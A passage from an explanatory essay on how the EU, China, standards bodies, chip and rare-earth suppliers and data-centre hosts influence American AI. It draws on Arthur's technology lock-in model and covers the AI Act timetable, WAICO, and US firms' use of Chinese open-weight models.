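| None | 23% |
| 6 adopters | 50% |
| 12 adopters | 77% |

A government can provide that head start by requiring public bodies to buy A, or by paying for the first dozen installations.

Acting late costs much more. In the earlier case where the systems are equally good, when A is 11 ahead, a subsidy of just over half a point per buyer is enough to win back those who naturally prefer B. When A is 40 ahead, it takes more than 15 points per buyer. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, concluded that small subsidies have no effect at that stage.

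The model leaves out buyers who wait or look ahead, and companies that own the systems or cut prices to win customers. Arthur also pointed out that two systems can coexist if extra adopters eventually stop adding value. People can sometimes escape lock-in by acting together. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article on economic history, uses the example of railway gauge, the distance between the rails. A gauge is more useful to a railway when more of its neighbours share it. In 1886 the railways of the American South moved the rails on more than 11,000 miles of track in about two days to match the rest of the country. They could do this because they had agreed on the date in advance.

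AI systems vary in how well they fit the model. A company that uses a chatbot to summarise emails can often switch to another within days. A company that has spent years writing software for one kind of chip can't easily switch chips, and a manufacturer that has designed its products around a technical standard faces much the same difficulty.

### The AI Act and the Brussels effect

The European Union has few frontier developers but about 450 million fairly rich consumers, and it decides what companies may sell to them. A company may apply EU rules worldwide because making a separate European version would cost more, and other governments may copy the rules into their own laws. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for this spread of EU rules.

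Whether a company makes a separate version for Europe depends on the rule. It can switch off a banned feature, such as emotion recognition in the workplace, for European customers only. But when a rule requires developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, the results apply everywhere, because the developer trains one model for the whole world. The Brussels effect should therefore be strongest for rules about how developers build and test models.

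The EU's AI Act contains both kinds of rule. It bans a few uses, puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants, and sets separate rules for general-purpose models like those behind chatbots. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the current timetable:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
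| February 2025 | Bans on certain uses |
| August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models, at first without fines for their developers |
| August 2026 | Most remaining rules, and enforcement |
| December 2026 | Further bans, added in 2026 |
| December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring (originally August 2026) |
| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices (originally August 2027) |

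The best evidence that the law changed what developers did comes from general-purpose models. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which explains how to comply. xAI signed only the chapter on safety, and Meta refused to sign. The signatories agreed to assess severe risks and report on them to EU officials. But several had already published their own safety policies, so the code probably changed what they must report more than how they train their models.

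Companies can also keep products out of Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld image-processing models from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation, though its main worry was the law on personal data. Withholding an open-weight model has limited effect because anyone can copy the files, but it does keep law-abiding European companies from using them.

Some governments have followed the EU. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, also puts extra duties on systems that could seriously affect people's lives or rights. Other powers have also influenced the EU. American officials and companies pressed it to soften its digital rules, and in mid-2026 it postponed the high-risk rules by 12 to 16 months. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU only gained time and left the law's excessive demands in place. People who want strict rules can be just as unhappy with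 the delay, because employers will keep buying hiring systems before the rules apply to them in December 2027, and some of those systems will be hard to replace by then.

### Who writes the standards?

A law usually states a goal, such as "appropriate" accuracy, and leaves engineers to work out how to measure it. In the EU, two committees, CEN and CENELEC, write standards that supply the details. If the European Commission approves a standard and publishes it officially, anyone who follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities assume the product meets the matching part of the law unless somebody shows otherwise. Companies can prove compliance in another way, but it is slower and riskier, so most products follow the standard.

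This gives the committees a good deal of power over the law, and they have affected it mainly by missing deadlines. The Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023. The committees missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025. The European Parliament's briefing lists the missing standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026. The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models.

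The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, run a joint committee on AI. Each participating country has one vote. A standard passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members who vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 40 votes are cast, 11 against are enough to block it. Under World Trade Organization rules, governments must base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist, so a standard can shape regulation in countries that had no part in writing it.

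Developers respond to these standards. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have obtained certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for how an organisation manages AI. Business customers ask for these certificates, so suppliers have a reason to get them even where no law requires it. The standard covers procedures, such as who is responsible for assessing risks, but does not limit what a model can do. A committee that takes three years to agree on a text would struggle to set such a limit, because the best models change every few months.

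### A new organisation in Shanghai

China has created a forum where it has more influence than at the ISO. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and ten African countries among them. WAICO had 37 members by August, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, published by SESEC, a European project that follows standardisation in China. Roughly two-fifths of the world's people live in the member countries, more than 40% of them in China. SESEC repeats a higher Chinese estimate of nearly half. The United States, Japan, India and the EU's members have stayed out.

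Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, went through the agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization article by article. It covers only civilian AI. One of the organisation's functions is to align members' AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards. Its council decides by consensus if it can, and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of those voting. Two-thirds of members make a quorum, so if 38 countries joined and only the minimum of 26 voted, 18 could carry a decision. The agreement takes effect after just three ratifications. China's legislature approved the first on 6 November, as reported in Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). By then there were 38 founding members, according to Cao and Sun (2026) in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, a report on the Chinese foreign ministry's briefing.

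The agreement doesn't require anyone to adopt a Chinese standard. In *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, another Chinese state media report, Sun and Zhou (2026) stress that membership puts no unnecessary limits on a country's AI and leaves it free to work with others. WAICO is more likely to spread Chinese technology through help than through rules, since it is meant to match countries that need AI with countries that supply it. At WAICO's launch, Xi Jinping also promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and offered 30 countries an AI system that warns of dangerous weather, according to Li (2026) in *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body*.

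In Arthur's model, the recipients of gifts like these correspond to the first dozen adopters. A weather service that installs a Chinese system will train its staff on it and probably buy compatible equipment later. But 5,000 places over five years is a modest start, fewer than ten a year for each developing country.

Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, see this diplomacy as a serious danger to the American position. It may become one, but so far WAICO has affected which agreements governments sign more than how they act. SESEC leaves open whether members will adopt Chinese-led standards, and notes that most have little technical capability of their own. Those members would struggle to write an alternative.

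### Free models from China

Chinese open-weight models are already widely used, including in the United States. In November 2026, after an investigation, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on China reported that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and close to the frontier. The chairs admitted that no American open-weight model matched them on both price and performance.

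The home-rental company Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. The models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The delivery company DoorDash has used 25 families of Chinese models. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) names Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, as the investigation's third example.

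These figures show that the models are useful, but they are weaker evidence that companies depend on them. DoorDash counted every model family that had cost it at least $5,000 to run, so all 25 together could have cost as little as $125,000. The company estimated that replacing one model, which was embedded in a larger system, would take six months, but it could switch away from most of the others. Li reports more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models, a count that exceeds the world's population because automated systems download the same files repeatedly.

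The committees compared Chinese models to the network equipment of Huawei and ZTE. Congress heard warnings about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and taxpayers later paid about $5 billion to remove it. The comparison is only partly right. A phone network needs spare parts and updates from its maker, whereas Airbnb runs Qwen on servers in the United States and has no contract with Alibaba, which can't switch those copies off. The committees accept that this arrangement greatly reduces the risk of user data reaching China, but warn that a model may behave in harmful ways that ordinary tests miss.

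Alibaba could, however, stop publishing new versions or charge for them. Customers would keep the old models, but those would fall behind within months. The House Homeland Security Committee thinks Chinese developers have already begun to seek payment.

Chinese developers have changed decisions in the United States by giving their models away, an effect that no treaty or standard has had on the leading bloc. In August 2025 OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since 2019. Sam Altman said one factor was the fear that the world would otherwise build mostly on Chinese ones. A year later, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) described a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The House chairs want to go further and bar Chinese models from federal contract work.

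### Machines, memory and magnets

A country can also influence AI by controlling something that developers need and can't quickly replace.

The Dutch government has never let ASML sell its most advanced lithography machines to China, after heavy American lobbying that began in 2018 and 2019. Chinese chipmakers have to use older machines and print each layer several times, which wastes more chips. The effect on China is large, but the Dutch government hardly made the decision on its own, because ASML's machines contain American parts, including the light source, which give Washington a legal basis for restricting their export. ASML's monopoly may not last. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype, though it had not yet made a working chip.

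**Memory.** AI chips need stacks of very fast memory beside the processor. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of it, and the American company Micron makes most of the rest. In December 2024 the United States restricted sales of this memory to China, including memory made in Korea, so here too Washington decided how to use an ally's advantage. But this memory is scarce, which gives the Korean companies some bargaining power. In October 2025 Altman went to Seoul to secure memory for OpenAI's data centres, and the preliminary agreements he signed there also included plans to build data centres in South Korea.

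**Rare earths** are a group of metals used in strong magnets and, in small amounts, throughout chipmaking. China refines about 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025 it responded to American tariffs by requiring export licences for seven of them. Within weeks Ford had to close a car factory in Chicago for lack of magnets. The United States retaliated in May by restricting sales of chip-design software to China, then lifted the restriction about five weeks later as part of a deal to restore rare-earth supplies. In July it also let Nvidia resume selling the H20, a weakened AI chip, to China. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked this decision to the magnet deal, although Nvidia had also lobbied for it.

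China threatened much wider controls in October 2025, with special scrutiny of rare earths for advanced chips, and suspended them after Trump and Xi met later that month. This is the clearest case of another power changing what the American government did about AI. But the risk of another rare earth cutoff did not stop Washington from tightening its chip rules again in November 2026. Each time China makes the threat, it also gives other countries a reason to open their own mines and refineries, which weakens the next threat.

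### Where to put the data centres

The largest data centres need as much electricity as a city. Developers go where they can get power, land and permits quickly, and governments that can provide these can ask for something in return.

The United Arab Emirates has cheap energy and ample money to invest. In May 2025 it agreed with the United States on a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, with OpenAI among its first users. The Emirates also promised to invest in American data centres at least as large as those at home. That same week, the Trump administration scrapped a rule from President Biden's last days in office that would have capped chip exports to most countries, including the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and India. Nvidia and many others had also opposed the rule, so Gulf money was only part of the reason.

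The United States also has leverage over the Gulf states. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati company G42 in 2024, G42 had to promise to remove Chinese equipment and cut back its Chinese ties. After the 2025 deal, the US Commerce Department took until November to approve up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips each for G42 and the Saudi company Humain.

India offers a large market as well as sites for data centres. Google announced in October 2025 that it would spend $15 billion over five years on a data-centre hub in Visakhapatnam, and Microsoft and Amazon promised even larger sums that December. In February 2026 the Indian government proposed a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign companies that serve customers abroad from Indian data centres. Incentives like this affect where companies build, but there is little sign yet that India has influenced which models they train there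 or how.

A host country gains bargaining power once a company has built a data centre there. Before construction, the company can choose another country, so the host has to make a good offer. Afterwards the company can't move the building, and the host can raise taxes or demand a share of the computing. Economists call this the "obsolescing bargain", and oil companies have long experience of it. Unlike oil wells, data centres depend on chips that go out of date within a few years, so a government that seized one would have frontier hardware only briefly and would depend on the United States to replace it.

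### The American answer: sell the whole package

In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme for exporting American AI as complete packages. A group of companies would offer a foreign government or industry everything from chips and data centres to models, security and applications, and federal agencies could help with loans and diplomacy. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the European regulation think tank CERRE, describes this as part of a wider change in which Washington is trying to influence every layer of AI, much as Beijing does.

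Lock-in is a good argument for the programme. A fairly small subsidy could put American systems ahead while a country's ministries and universities are still choosing which AI systems to use, but the same subsidy might achieve nothing ten years later.

But the customer doesn't have to accept the whole package. A ministry can buy American chips and run Qwen on them, as Airbnb does. The hardware may then become hard to replace while the model remains easy to change, so the United States would get only part of what it wanted. American export controls also work against the programme, because they give even willing customers a reason to maintain a Chinese alternative.

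### When can a forecaster look only at the United States?

A forecast based only on the three leading American companies and their government leaves out the foreign suppliers they rely on.

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that American companies will finish their planned data centres on time if nothing interrupts their foreign supplies. Four foreign suppliers are essential, and each has a 95% chance of delivering. If their troubles are independent, the chance of success is

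0.8 × 0.95<sup>4</sup> ≈ 65%.

If only one event, such as a war over Taiwan, could stop any of them, and it would stop all four, the chance is 0.8 × 0.95 = 76%. The forecaster therefore needs to know whether the suppliers would fail separately or together. (All these numbers are invented.)

Some forecasts are much more exposed than others:

| Forecast | What other powers could do | Is it safe to study only the United States? |
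|---|---|---|
| An American company automates AI research by the end of 2028 | Cut off chips, memory or rare earths | Mostly, unless there is a war or a long embargo |
| Washington keeps a new chip restriction for a year | China can retaliate | No, as the dispute over chip-design software showed |
| American start-ups build mainly on American models | Chinese developers can release better free ones | No |
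| European hospitals adopt a certain AI system by 2029 | The EU can require changes or refuse it | No |

A short-term forecast can give little weight to measures that are slow to take effect. The EU's rules for high-risk systems can hardly affect what American companies can build in 2027, because they don't apply until December of that year. WAICO has yet to produce a standard. Export bans, however, work within weeks. A forecaster can also ignore a country's power over AI if it would use that power only as the leading bloc wishes. For years, a forecaster could have correctly predicted Dutch policy on ASML's best machines from American policy.

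Under the lock-in model, a few early contracts may decide which AI systems Indonesia or Kenya will use in 2035, so even a perfect forecast of American technology would not be enough to predict the outcome. Forecasters could make better predictions by following those contracts, which are public more often than AI companies' plans are.

### Is the market becoming multipolar?

The British foreign-policy institute Chatham House argues that many countries may develop competitive AI industries if current trends continue. Rising military spending is helping AI companies grow in places such as Israel, South Korea and Ukraine. Technology companies are working more closely with their own governments, which makes foreign customers distrust them. Many of those customers want to be self-sufficient even if it costs more. Investors may also lose patience with the huge sums American companies are spending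 on frontier AI and turn to cheaper open models.

Chatham House also divides the AI race into three parts: reaching the frontier, spreading AI through the economy and finding applications for it. It expects smaller countries to do better in the last two. That is plausible, because an Indian company can use a free model to build a good medical assistant without spending billions on training. Chatham House describes its conclusions as "inevitably speculative".

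The evidence for independence at the frontier is much weaker. Spending has not collapsed. According to RAND, countries other than the United States and China together had only 11% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If they doubled that share and the entire gain came from the American share, the United States would still have 66%, three times their combined share.

Countries can use rules instead of compute to shape AI, but rules take longer. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and lawmakers had to add a chapter on general-purpose models during negotiations. The law will be fully in effect in August 2028, seven years after the proposal.

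More suppliers don't always mean less dependence, either. A bank in Nairobi might use an assistant from an Indian company, based on Alibaba's Qwen model and running on Taiwanese-made Nvidia chips in a data centre that Microsoft operates. Although the bank has suppliers in several countries, it would lose its assistant the day Washington ordered Microsoft to close the account. Alibaba, by contrast, couldn't take back the model. For now, many countries can delay or redirect parts of AI, but very few could manage without the United States.

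CERRE is somewhat more hopeful, because it thinks private power is less concentrated in the rest of the industry than at the frontier, and that models may become cheap and interchangeable. It advises the EU to join "middle powers" such as Japan, Canada and Britain in a common approach, with moderate regulation and strong competition law, rather than imitate the United States or China. Amazon and Microsoft, which supported the project, would probably welcome the moderate regulation but not the competition law.

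Arthur's model supports acting together. If five countries each give a different national system its first three adopters, none of those systems comes close to a lead of ten. If all five back the same system, it starts 15 ahead, provided that no American or Chinese system has already taken the lead. But the countries would have to agree on one system, and each would prefer its own.
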